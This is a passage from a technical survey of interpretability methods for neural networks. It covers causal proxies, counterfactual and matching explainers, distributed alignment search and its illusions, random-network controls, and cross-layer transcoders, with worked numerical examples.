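The evidence for the proxies is better than for most explainers discussed so far. Wu and colleagues measured the proxies' error against the target network's output on edited reviews, including cases where the network reacts differently from a human reader. A model unrelated to restaurant ratings would fail this test. They also tested the proxies on groups of reviews outside the training data, so a proxy could not succeed by memorising the target network's answers. A low error supports the claim that *if this reviewer had disliked the food, the target network would have given roughly this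 rating*. People need this kind of claim for many purposes, such as checking whether a hiring model reacts to gender.

The hidden-state proxy's results don't support the claim that the target network has a food variable and uses it as the proxy does, because training created the slices and the same swaps failed in the original BERT. *pyvene* (2024), which presents a library for interventions, lists interchange intervention training as a way to induce causal structures in a network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) adds that assigning the variables to different parts of the network can give different results. The original BERT may still represent food elsewhere or in another form, but finding that representation would require searching the unchanged network.

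The proxy starts from the target network's weights, which gives it a link to the target's internals that an S-Learner lacks. But Wu and colleagues did not measure how much of the original computation remains after retraining, and the losses reward the proxy only for matching outputs.

Even the claim about behaviour needs more support, because a *related* model might pass the test. BERT and the crowdworkers react almost equally to food, so a proxy that had learned how people rate restaurants, and nothing about BERT, would predict the effect of food well. A comparison of two simple baselines also suggests this problem. One predicts the average effect of each change on the crowdworkers' ratings, and the other predicts its average effect on BERT's output. Their L2 errors were 0.81 and 0.80, so using BERT's averages instead of the crowdworkers' barely improved the predictions. Both baselines ignore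 the individual review, which may explain their large errors.

Wu and colleagues do not report three controls that would help to settle this:

- *A target swap.* Score BERT's proxy against RoBERTa's reactions to the same edits. If the error stayed near 0.45, the proxy would be describing sentiment classifiers in general rather than BERT.
- *An input-only baseline.* Train the same architecture on the crowdworkers' ratings of the edited reviews instead of BERT's outputs, then score it against BERT. Service would be the most revealing concept, because BERT and the crowdworkers differ most there.
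- *A different starting point.* Train a proxy on BERT's outputs, but start from weights that never belonged to the target network. This would show how much the copied weights contribute. The ablation with random weights doesn't answer the question, since a macro-F1 of 0.08 suggests that the model had no training at all.

### Missing concepts

All of these results assume the concept list is complete. Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, show why that matters for explainers built on concept labels. Suppose good food adds two stars and good service adds one, but nobody has recorded service. If restaurants with good food always have good service, a regression on food alone will estimate that good food adds three stars.

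Gao and Chen hid concepts from the explainers on CEBaB and compared the explainers' errors. Their version of the L2 error gives higher values than Wu and colleagues', so the numbers below can be compared only with each other. With BERT as the target and one concept hidden, the S-Learner's error was 1.10 and the input-based proxy's was 0.98. With two hidden, the S-Learner's error rose to 1.29, but the proxy's rose only to 1.01. The proxy reads the whole review, so it can pick up information about service from the text even when the service label is hidden.

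Their own method, MCCE, adds *pseudo-concepts*, which are numbers computed from the text's internal representation and constrained to be uncorrelated with the recorded concepts. Its errors of 0.99 and 1.02 are indistinguishable from the proxy's. The pseudo-concepts improve the estimates for food, but because they have no names, they don't explain what else moved the prediction.

### Running the target on substitute texts

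The proxies and their targets date from 2022, and practical problems have made the method less useful since then. Building a proxy requires copying the target network's weights, which outsiders can't do with a closed model such as GPT-4o. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, also object that every target needs its own trained explainer.

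*Counterfactual generation* and *matching* both run the target network itself on a substitute for the edited text. In generation, a large language model rewrites the review to change one concept while keeping related concepts fixed. Matching instead searches for an existing text that resembles the original but has the new concept value, which can be up to 1,000 times faster. The predicted effect is the target network's output on the substitute minus its output on the original. Because both outputs come from the target network, no auxiliary pathway can solve the task in its place, and errors can come only from a poor substitute.

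Wu and colleagues had already tried a version of this approach with GPT-3 as the editor. With human-written examples in the prompt, its L2 error for RoBERTa was 0.48, compared with 0.47 for the hidden-state proxy. For the LSTM, its error was lower than the proxy's, at 0.49 compared with 0.54. Gat and colleagues extended the tests to two large language models with no special training for the task, and found that the generation approach explained models very well on CEBaB.

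Gat and colleagues also proposed a less demanding standard than estimating the exact effect. An explainer is *order-faithful* if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger true effect. They proved that methods based on approximate counterfactuals meet this standard and that purely correlational methods can fail it. The proof assumes that the approximate counterfactuals produce, on average, the same predictions as the true ones, which may not hold in practice.

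A newer benchmark suggests that they often don't. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) contains three datasets of nurse interviews, medical forum posts and job applications, with texts of over 300 words. Toker and colleagues wrote a causal model of how the concepts influence each other, instead of asking people to edit texts. GPT-4o then turned each set of concept values into a text, using a fixed story template and an invented author. To create a counterfactual, they changed one concept, updated any concepts that depend on it, and had GPT-4o rewrite the text from the same template and author.

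The tests covered five targets, from small fine-tuned models to GPT-4o. The error below is the mean of the three CEBaB distances, and the order score is the share of comparisons in which the explainer ranks two changes correctly.

| Explainer | Error, all targets | Order score, all targets | Error, DeBERTa | Error, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
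| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

This reverses the ranking on CEBaB, where written counterfactuals beat matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that CEBaB rewards language models for imitating human edits, which are easy to imitate in short reviews. That is plausible, but the two benchmarks also measure different effects. A CEBaB edit holds the other concepts fixed, while a change in *LIBERTy* can alter several at once, and an editor has to guess which. Matching draws its substitutes from texts that the same causal model produced, which gives it an advantage it might not have on real job applications. Its error for DeBERTa may also be very low because DeBERTa is itself a fine-tuned encoder.

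Other recent work applies the same idea more widely. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) keeps the original model and adds a causal model of the concepts and a mapping from concept values to inputs. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses concept effects to check language models' explanations of their own answers. It counts an explanation as faithful when the concepts mentioned most often are those whose changes most affect the answer.

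*LIBERTy* did not test causal proxies or the S-Learner, but its target models differ enough that swapping one for another would be an informative test. In the nurse interviews, changing the nurse's race shifted GPT-4o's predicted probabilities of workplace violence by a total of 0.724 on average, compared with 0.224 for Llama-3.1. An explainer that produced the same estimate for both models would be badly wrong about at least one.

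## Alignment maps from network activations to causal models

Training created the hidden-state proxy's food slice, so it is still unclear whether the original BERT represents food anywhere. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) is a way to look for such a representation without changing the target network's weights. It trains only an *alignment map*, which translates the network's activations into the variables of a proposed causal model. This map is the auxiliary pathway, and a powerful enough map can make almost any causal model appear to fit.

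### Learning a rotation

A causal model here is a small program, such as "compute *p*, compute *q*, output true if both are true". It is a *causal abstraction* of a network if its variables can be matched to parts of the network's state so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the theory as a foundation for finding understandable algorithms that faithfully simplify a network's low-level details.

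The two-variable network at the start matched each variable to one unit, with *u* standing for *p*. But networks often spread a variable over many units. Geiger and colleagues therefore developed DAS, which searches for *directions*, or weighted mixtures of units. As Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the method, it works as follows:

1. Propose a causal model, then choose a layer of the network and the number of dimensions that each variable may occupy.
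2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate both sets of activations with a learned matrix.
3. Replace the base input's values in the variable's dimensions with those of the source input.
4. Rotate the result back and let the frozen network finish its computation.
5. Make the same swap in the causal model and note its output, *y*.
6. Adjust the rotation to make the network more likely to output *y*.

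For a single variable, the activation after the swap is

*h* = *h*(base) + *R*ᵀ(*R* *h*(source) − *R* *h*(base))

where the rows of *R* are the variable's directions. Training minimises

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y* | base input, swap)

over many pairs of inputs. The final score is the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

A hypothetical network with two hidden units shows why the rotation matters. Its hidden units are *h*₁ = 0.6*p* − 0.8*q* and *h*₂ = 0.8*p* + 0.6*q*, and its output is true when 1.4*h*₂ − 0.2*h*₁ exceeds 1.5.

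| *p* | *q* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | 1.4*h*₂ − 0.2*h*₁ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | false |
| 0 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | false |
| 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | true |

The network computes "*p* and *q*", but neither unit stands for *p* or *q*. With *p* = 0, *q* = 1 as the base and *p* = 1, *q* = 0 as the source, swapping *p* should make the output true. Swapping only *h*₁ gives the activations (0.6, 0.6) and a weighted sum of 0.72, so the output stays false. If we match *h*₁ to *p* and *h*₂ to *q*, 24 of the 32 possible swaps (75%) give the predicted output. A network that always outputs "false" would also score 75%, because only 8 of the 32 swaps should produce "true".

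Now suppose DAS learns the direction (0.6, 0.8). Along it, the base has the value 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, and the source has the value 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. The swap adds 1 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base activations, which gives (−0.2, 1.4), the same activations the network produces when both inputs are true. The sum is 2.0, so the output is true. With the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) standing for *q*, all 32 swaps succeed. If the standard logistic function converts the sum's distance from the threshold into a probability, the loss for this base and source is 1.16 when we swap *h*₁ and 0.47 when we swap along the learned direction.

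In this example, the rotation uncovers variables the network uses. But DAS would have kept any rotation that produced the right outputs, whatever the reason.

### A network that chooses where to intervene

Ordinary DAS requires someone to choose which positions in a text to examine. A language model has separate activations for each token (a word or piece of a word), and trying every position and layer is slow. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of position with a *hypernetwork*, a second network that sets up the intervention.

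The hypernetwork receives a description of a concept, such as "the country of a city", along with the target network's activations on two prompts. It picks a token in each prompt and a subspace for the concept. In one example, the base prompt is "Vienna is in" and the source prompt is "I love Paris". The hypernetwork pairs the last token of "Vienna" with "Paris". Copying the values in the country subspace from "Paris" to "Vienna" makes the target network output "France".

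Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama3-8B with RAVEL, a benchmark for separating an entity's attributes. If a prompt asks for Albert Einstein's field of study and the source text mentions Marie Curie, swapping in Curie's field should change the answer from "physics" to "chemistry", but swapping in her birth year should leave it unchanged. The *cause* score is the share of swaps that change the targeted attribute as intended, the *iso* score is the share that leave other attributes unchanged, and the *disentangle* score is their average. The baseline, MDAS, is a version of DAS that is trained on several attributes at once and always intervenes on the entity's last token.

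| Method | Cities, cause | Cities, iso | Disentangle, average of five domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 55.8 | 77.9 | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS, one model per domain | 70.8 | 93.9 | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, one model for all domains | 58.8 | 90.5 | 80.7 |
| Symmetric HyperDAS, one model per domain | 76.9 | 90.9 | 76.9 |
| Symmetric HyperDAS, one model for all domains | 16.8 | 94.7 | 54.8 |

The disentangle score has a floor of about 50, because a method that never changes anything gets a perfect iso score. The last row is close to that floor. HyperDAS's advantage also varies by domain. For Nobel laureates and occupations, it had slightly lower cause scores than MDAS (55.4 against 56.0, and 50.4 against 50.7), so its entire advantage there came from leaving other attributes unchanged.

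Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a method this powerful might inject information into the target network instead of finding it there. They adopted several limits to reduce the risk:

- **A linear subspace.** The swap can only copy values along a set of perpendicular directions, 128 of the 4,096 available.
- **A mask on the base prompt.** The hypernetwork knows which attribute to change. If it could also tell which attribute the prompt asks about, it could intervene somewhere effective when the two match and do nothing when they differ. That would score well without locating any concept, so Sun and colleagues hide the attribute in the base prompt from the hypernetwork.
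- **One-to-one pairing.** During training, a swap can blend the activations of many tokens. In the final evaluation, each token can exchange values with only one other. A training penalty prepares the hypernetwork for this.
- **Symmetry.** If a concept has a location, reading it and writing it should involve the same place. The symmetric versions train the hypernetwork to treat the two prompts interchangeably.

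For occupations, Sun and colleagues compared versions of HyperDAS trained with no pairing penalty, a moderate one and a heavy one. All three had disentangle scores of about 94% when blending was allowed. Under one-to-one pairing, the version with no penalty did poorly, and the version with the heavy penalty, which blended all the activations, failed entirely. A high score from unrestricted swaps was therefore not evidence that HyperDAS had found a concept's location.

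The best version violates the symmetry requirement. For cities with three-token names, it reads attributes from the last token in at least 95% of cases but usually writes them to the second-last. In a late layer, it also writes to punctuation in prompts formatted as computer data, a location not previously known to store attributes. These write locations may reveal how Llama passes information between tokens, or they may just be places where an inserted value happens to steer the output. The RAVEL scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

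### Maps that fit any causal model

The same network can fail when the map is restricted to a rotation and pass when other maps are allowed. In the two-variable network at the start, treating unit *u* as *p* failed on 6 of 32 swaps. But *u* and *v* give two equations in *p* and *q*, so a map can solve for *p* and *q*, swap *p*, and convert the result back into *u* and *v*. Every swap then produces activations that occur on a real input, and all 32 succeed. No rotation can make all 32 succeed. In the failing example worked through at the start, the best possible direction raises the sum only from 0.950 to 0.951, still short of 1.

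Sutter and colleagues prove that without any restriction the test means nothing. Under five assumptions, *any* causal model that solves a task is an abstraction of *any* network that solves it:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Each layer's activations still identify the input exactly. Sutter and colleagues show that this almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if the numbers have unlimited precision.
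- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the causal model's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If the activations identify the input, a complex map can recover that input and compute whatever value the causal model would assign to a variable. If every output can be produced by some activation, the map can convert the swapped values into an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The map then computes the answer itself, and the network only outputs it. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem does not imply that training would find such a map.

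Their experiments suggest that it often can. They compared three maps: the identity (which uses individual units), a rotation, and a *reversible network* (a flexible non-linear map that can be run backwards to recover its input). In the first task, the target was a small three-layer network that decided with over 99% accuracy whether two comparisons agree, (*a* = *b*) = (*c* = *d*). With a rotation, the accuracy of swaps for the intermediate comparisons fell sharply in the third layer, which looks like evidence about where the network computes them. But with the non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Even when the target's weights were random, accuracy with the most complex map exceeded 80%.

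For one causal model, accuracy stayed near 50% with all three maps. This causal model copied the first item, *a*, and then computed the answer in a single step. Sutter and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to a reversible network that was too small, since the activations do seem to encode *a*.

The second task was *indirect object identification* with Pythia, a family of language models. In a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed causal model has one variable, which records whether the names repeat in the same order or the reverse order.

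| Pythia model | Learns the task? | Swap accuracy with random weights, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| 31 million parameters | No | 100% |
| 70 million | No | 100% |
| 160 million | Yes | 100% |
| 410 million | Yes | 100% |

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but these results include random networks, which have no method of identifying indirect objects. The perfect score must therefore come from the map. The two small models scored lower after full training than before it, perhaps because information about the input is harder to extract from their trained activations.

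### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

Allowing only linear maps is an obvious reply. On the largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training at roughly the same pace as the model's own accuracy and approached 100% only at the end, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout. This makes the linear map look more informative. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map's accuracy was also sometimes higher than the model's, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself.

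A linear map would miss variables that networks encode non-linearly, and there is growing evidence that some variables are encoded this way. Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear map when there is reason to believe that the variables of interest are encoded linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow for a given gain in accuracy.

A second reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those it was trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the non-linear map on sets of names that did not overlap, it failed. It had presumably learned which activations went with which names rather than a general variable for name order. The maps with near-perfect scores had also passed a test on unseen data, but without this strict separation of names. The value of a held-out test therefore depends on how its data differ from the training data.

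### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a failure that neither reply addresses. The map is linear, a single direction, and it works on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, but the swap succeeds by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use.

Their smallest example is a network that returns its input *x*. It has three hidden units with the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃.

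- *h*₁ varies with the input but is *disconnected*, because its output weight is zero.
- *h*₂ is *dormant*. It could change the output but is always zero.
- *h*₃ carries the signal.

Swapping *h*₃ between two inputs changes the output as expected. But so does a swap along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 3, it works like this:

1. The base activations are (1, 0, 1) and the source activations are (3, 0, 3).
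2. The two differ along the chosen direction only because *h*₁ differs.
3. Replacing the base's value along that direction adds (1, 1, 0), which gives (2, 1, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, the same as for the source input.

The disconnected unit supplies the information, which affects the output through the dormant unit. Both directions have perfect interchange intervention accuracy, although the network never uses *h*₁ and *h*₂ to pass on its input. Swapping both units in full reveals this, because the activations become (3, 0, 1) but the output stays at 1.

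Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. Earlier researchers had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name comes first, and later heads use this signal to pick the right name. The signal travels through the *residual stream*, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Layer 8 also has a feed-forward block (MLP) whose 3,072 hidden units lie between the two groups of heads, but the earlier researchers found that it contributes little. The block compresses its hidden units into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activations can't affect anything downstream.

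Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this block and another in the residual stream. They swapped the activation along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows how far the model's preference for the right name fell. A fall of 100% means that the model has no preference on average, and a larger fall means that it favours the wrong name.

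| What the swap replaced | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Swapping the whole MLP block slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but swapping one direction inside it reduced that preference by 47%. Removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output eliminated most of this effect, as in the three-unit network. Only a few answers flipped, but Makelov and colleagues consider the reduction in preference large for one component when several normally contribute to the same signal. After replacing the block's weights with random ones,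 they found a direction with a stronger effect.

The residual stream direction passed the same checks. It was also close to the direction to which the later heads are most sensitive (cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions), and the attention heads known to produce the signal write to it. DAS can therefore find a direction that the network uses, but most of the evidence for this came from outside DAS.

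Factual recall showed the same pattern. In GPT-2 XL, a one-dimensional swap could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part or swapped the whole block. They argue that this explains why, in earlier work, editing a fact in a language model worked even in layers that didn't seem to store it.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad, since some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They also argue that the illusions seen in practice are artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. They still credit the examples with advancing the field. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the later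 conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

The first objection has some merit for the three-unit network. Makelov and colleagues note that a suitable rotation of its hidden layer turns the "illusory" direction into the one that carries the signal, and the other two into a disconnected and dormant pair. Which direction counts as real therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. They reply that this does not apply to GPT-2, because the rotation would have to mix the MLP block with the residual stream, which are separate components.

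Alternatively, the MLP block may really represent name order twice, in two subspaces that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because it would require similar cancelling pairs in every MLP block between two components that exchange a signal. Either way, the one-direction swap reveals little about what the block normally contributes. The −8% from swapping the whole block is better evidence of that.

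### Random networks as a control

The results from random weights suggest that, before accepting any explanation of a trained network, researchers should apply the same method to a network that can't contain the proposed mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper collects similar results from interpretability, where methods including saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction have produced plausible explanations of random networks.

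It proposes a statistical test. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score *T*, such as interchange intervention accuracy. Then apply it to *B* copies of the network with random weights and compute

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least *T*) / (*B* + 1)

If all 20 random copies score lower than the trained network, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. If a non-linear map reached 100% on the trained network and all 20 copies, as Sutter and colleagues' results suggest it might, *p* would be 21/21 = 1, and the perfect score would provide no evidence.

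The paper demonstrates this with *probes*, simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat the random versions significantly. The layers that didn't may still contain the information, because words themselves reveal a good deal about sentiment and grammar, and random layers pass much of it on. Comparing with a random network separates what training added from what was already in the input.

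The choice of random network matters for the same reason. One of the paper's tests measured how well probes on a small Pythia model could locate places from their names. The random network had randomised main layers but kept the trained word representations, which already accounted for about 45% of the variation in coordinates. This figure fell to about 38% by the last random layer but rose slightly through the trained layers, so the trained model did add some geographical structure.

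### Two pathways that each suffice

Passing this test shows that an explanation fits the trained network better than a random one. It does not show that no other explanation fits equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simpler model that answers questions about the network, and judges it by its average error:

*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, explanation *e*'s answer to *q*)

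where *D* measures the difference between two answers. If the questions are interchange interventions and *D* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − *L*. An explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only one with the lowest error, apart from differences that don't matter. The set of questions partly determines whether one is.

The paper's example is a network with one input, *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, *A* and *B*, both copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Four explanations are possible, depending on which units they include. An explanation sets any unit it leaves out to 0 and ignores interventions on it.

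| | *X* = 0 | *X* = 1 | *X* = 0, *A* set to 1 | *X* = 0, *B* set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only *A* matters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only *B* matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, three of the four explanations match the network perfectly, so comparing outputs can't show which of the three is correct. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out the correct one, which includes both units, and still can't decide between *A* and *B*, because exchanging them leaves the network unchanged. Deleting either unit alone would also mislead, because the other still produces the right output, making the deleted unit look irrelevant.

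Setting *A* to 1 when *X* is 0 is an interchange intervention, because it gives *A* the value it would have on the other input. The last two columns show that only the explanation with both units predicts the result of every such swap. More generally, if some explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that do.

The interventions work here because the candidates are two known units. In a large network, researchers rarely know in advance which swaps would separate them, and redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts. DAS makes this harder because it learns the direction along which it swaps. In the three-unit network, *h*₃ and the illusory direction both pass every one-dimensional swap, and only swapping *h*₁ and *h*₂ together tells them apart.

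## Transcoders as replacements for a network's layers

Unlike distributed alignment search, *transcoders* don't require researchers to propose a causal model first. They learn a large set of features from a network's activity, then replace some of its layers so that researchers can trace which features led to an output. Because the resulting *replacement model* does much of the target network's computation itself, its auxiliary pathway could produce the same outputs in a different way from the network.

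### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a layer's activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. It approximates the activations *x* as

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

where *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *a*ᵢ is how active that feature is. Training rewards a close reconstruction and penalises activity. Researchers then name each feature after the texts that activate it most, for example "Texas".

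An autoencoder reconstructs its own input, so it describes what a layer's activations contain but not how the next layer uses them. Good scores can also be misleading. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

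A transcoder has the same structure but a different goal. It receives the *input* of an MLP block and predicts that block's *output*:

*a* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*ŷ* = *W*₂*a* + *b*₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, *W*₁ and *b*₁ determine what activates each feature, and *W*₂ and *b*₂ determine what each feature adds to the output. Training minimises the squared difference between *ŷ* and the block's real output, plus a penalty for feature activity. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

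Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to *cross-layer transcoders*. A feature in one of these takes its input from the residual stream at a single layer but can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP block at layer *l* is

*ŷ*(*l*) = Σ *W*(*k*→*l*) *a*(*k*), summed over all layers *k* up to *l*

where *a*(*k*) holds the activities of the features at layer *k*, and *W*(*k*→*l*) holds what they add at layer *l*. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus the sparsity penalty

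λ Σ tanh(*c* · ‖*w*ᵢ‖ · *a*ᵢ), summed over all features

where *w*ᵢ joins everything that feature *i* adds at any layer into one long vector, and λ and *c* are settings. The tanh function levels off at 1, so each active feature costs at most λ, however many layers it adds to.

Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on a typical token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active, and an error of about 21.7%.

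### Building the replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues first replaced every MLP block in the 18-layer model with the transcoder's reconstruction and ran the resulting model on its own. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which makes the test harder than one on ordinary text. Because the original was correct on all of these prompts, agreement with it is the same as accuracy, so the 50% doesn't measure whether the replacement reproduces the original's mistakes.

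Small errors accumulate from layer to layer when the replacement runs alone. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model:

1. Run the original network on the prompt and record its internal values.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with the cross-layer transcoder.
3. Freeze the *attention patterns*, which set how much information each token receives from the others, at their recorded values.
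4. Freeze the denominators that the network uses to *normalise* its activations, or keep them at a workable scale.
5. At each layer and token, add an *error term*, which is the recorded MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction.

With attention and normalisation frozen, every path from one feature to another is linear, so a feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, prompt tokens and error terms, up to a constant. Each earlier feature contributes its activity times a fixed weight. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as the arrows of an *attribution graph*, which leads from the prompt to the predicted token. They then remove the nodes and arrows with the least influence. For one acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes.

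### Why the exact match is uninformative

The local replacement model reproduces the original output exactly on its prompt because error terms make up the difference between each transcoder's prediction and the MLP block's actual output. Suppose one number in an MLP block's output is 5 and the transcoder predicts 3. The error term is 2, and 3 + 2 = 5. A useless transcoder that predicted −40 would get an error term of 45, and the sum would still be 5. Every later layer then receives its original input, so the final output is unchanged.

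The correction works like the residual term that can make a post-hoc concept bottleneck model accurate even when its concepts are meaningless, except that here it is a constant copied from the target network for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues say that the match does not guarantee that the local model uses the same mechanism as the target network. They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

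Frozen attention can also hide the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the token after "(B" in the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the graph takes as given.

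### Replacement and completeness scores

Since the output always matches, Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. They take the absolute size of every arrow and rescale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its arrows. Two scores follow:

- The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to prompt tokens through features, without ending at an error term.
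- The *completeness score* is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error terms, with more weight for nodes that influence the output more.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, and the feature gets half of its input from the prompt and half from another error term. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The completeness score weights the output at 1 and the feature at 0.8, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8), or about 0.67. Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit to paths that start at an error term and reach the output through a feature, while replacement counts only paths that start at the prompt.

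For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

| 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Completeness is nearly equal, so the difference in replacement probably comes from the length of the paths. If 80% of the input at each step comes from features or tokens, a two-step path retains 0.8² = 64% of its influence and a four-step path 41%. In a graph for another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

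Short paths are easier to read, but a method can shorten a path by omitting a step that the network takes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at layer 1. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer graph did not. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if these features reinforce each other in the original network, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful.

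### A shortcut from city to capital

Suppose a network answers the question "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" in two steps. The MLP block at layer 1 turns "Dallas" into "Texas", and the block at layer 2 turns "Texas" into "Austin". A cross-layer transcoder could reproduce both outputs in either of these ways:

| | Added at layer 1 | Added at layer 2 | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
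| Faithful | "Dallas" feature adds "Texas" | "Texas" feature adds "Austin" | 2 |
| Shortcut | "Dallas" feature adds "Texas" | The same "Dallas" feature adds "Austin" | 1 |

Both transcoders reconstruct both layers with zero error, so all error terms are zero and both graphs have perfect replacement and completeness scores. In the shortcut's graph, "Dallas" leads directly to "Austin", but the network did not find the answer that way. In the network with two sufficient pathways, each candidate explanation at least included a unit that the network used, whereas here the direct route exists only in the transcoder.

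Training favors the shortcut because its penalty is lower. Suppose "Texas" and "Austin" are perpendicular vectors of length 1, each feature has an activity of 1, and *c* is 1. The faithful version's penalty is then 2λ × tanh(1), or about 1.52λ. The shortcut's single feature has a joined vector of length √2, so its penalty is λ × tanh(1.41), or about 0.89λ.

An interchange intervention distinguishes the faithful transcoder from the shortcut. If researchers replace "Texas" with "California" between the layers, the original network outputs "Sacramento", and so does the faithful transcoder if it has a matching "California" feature. The shortcut still outputs "Austin" because its layer 2 output doesn't depend on the state.

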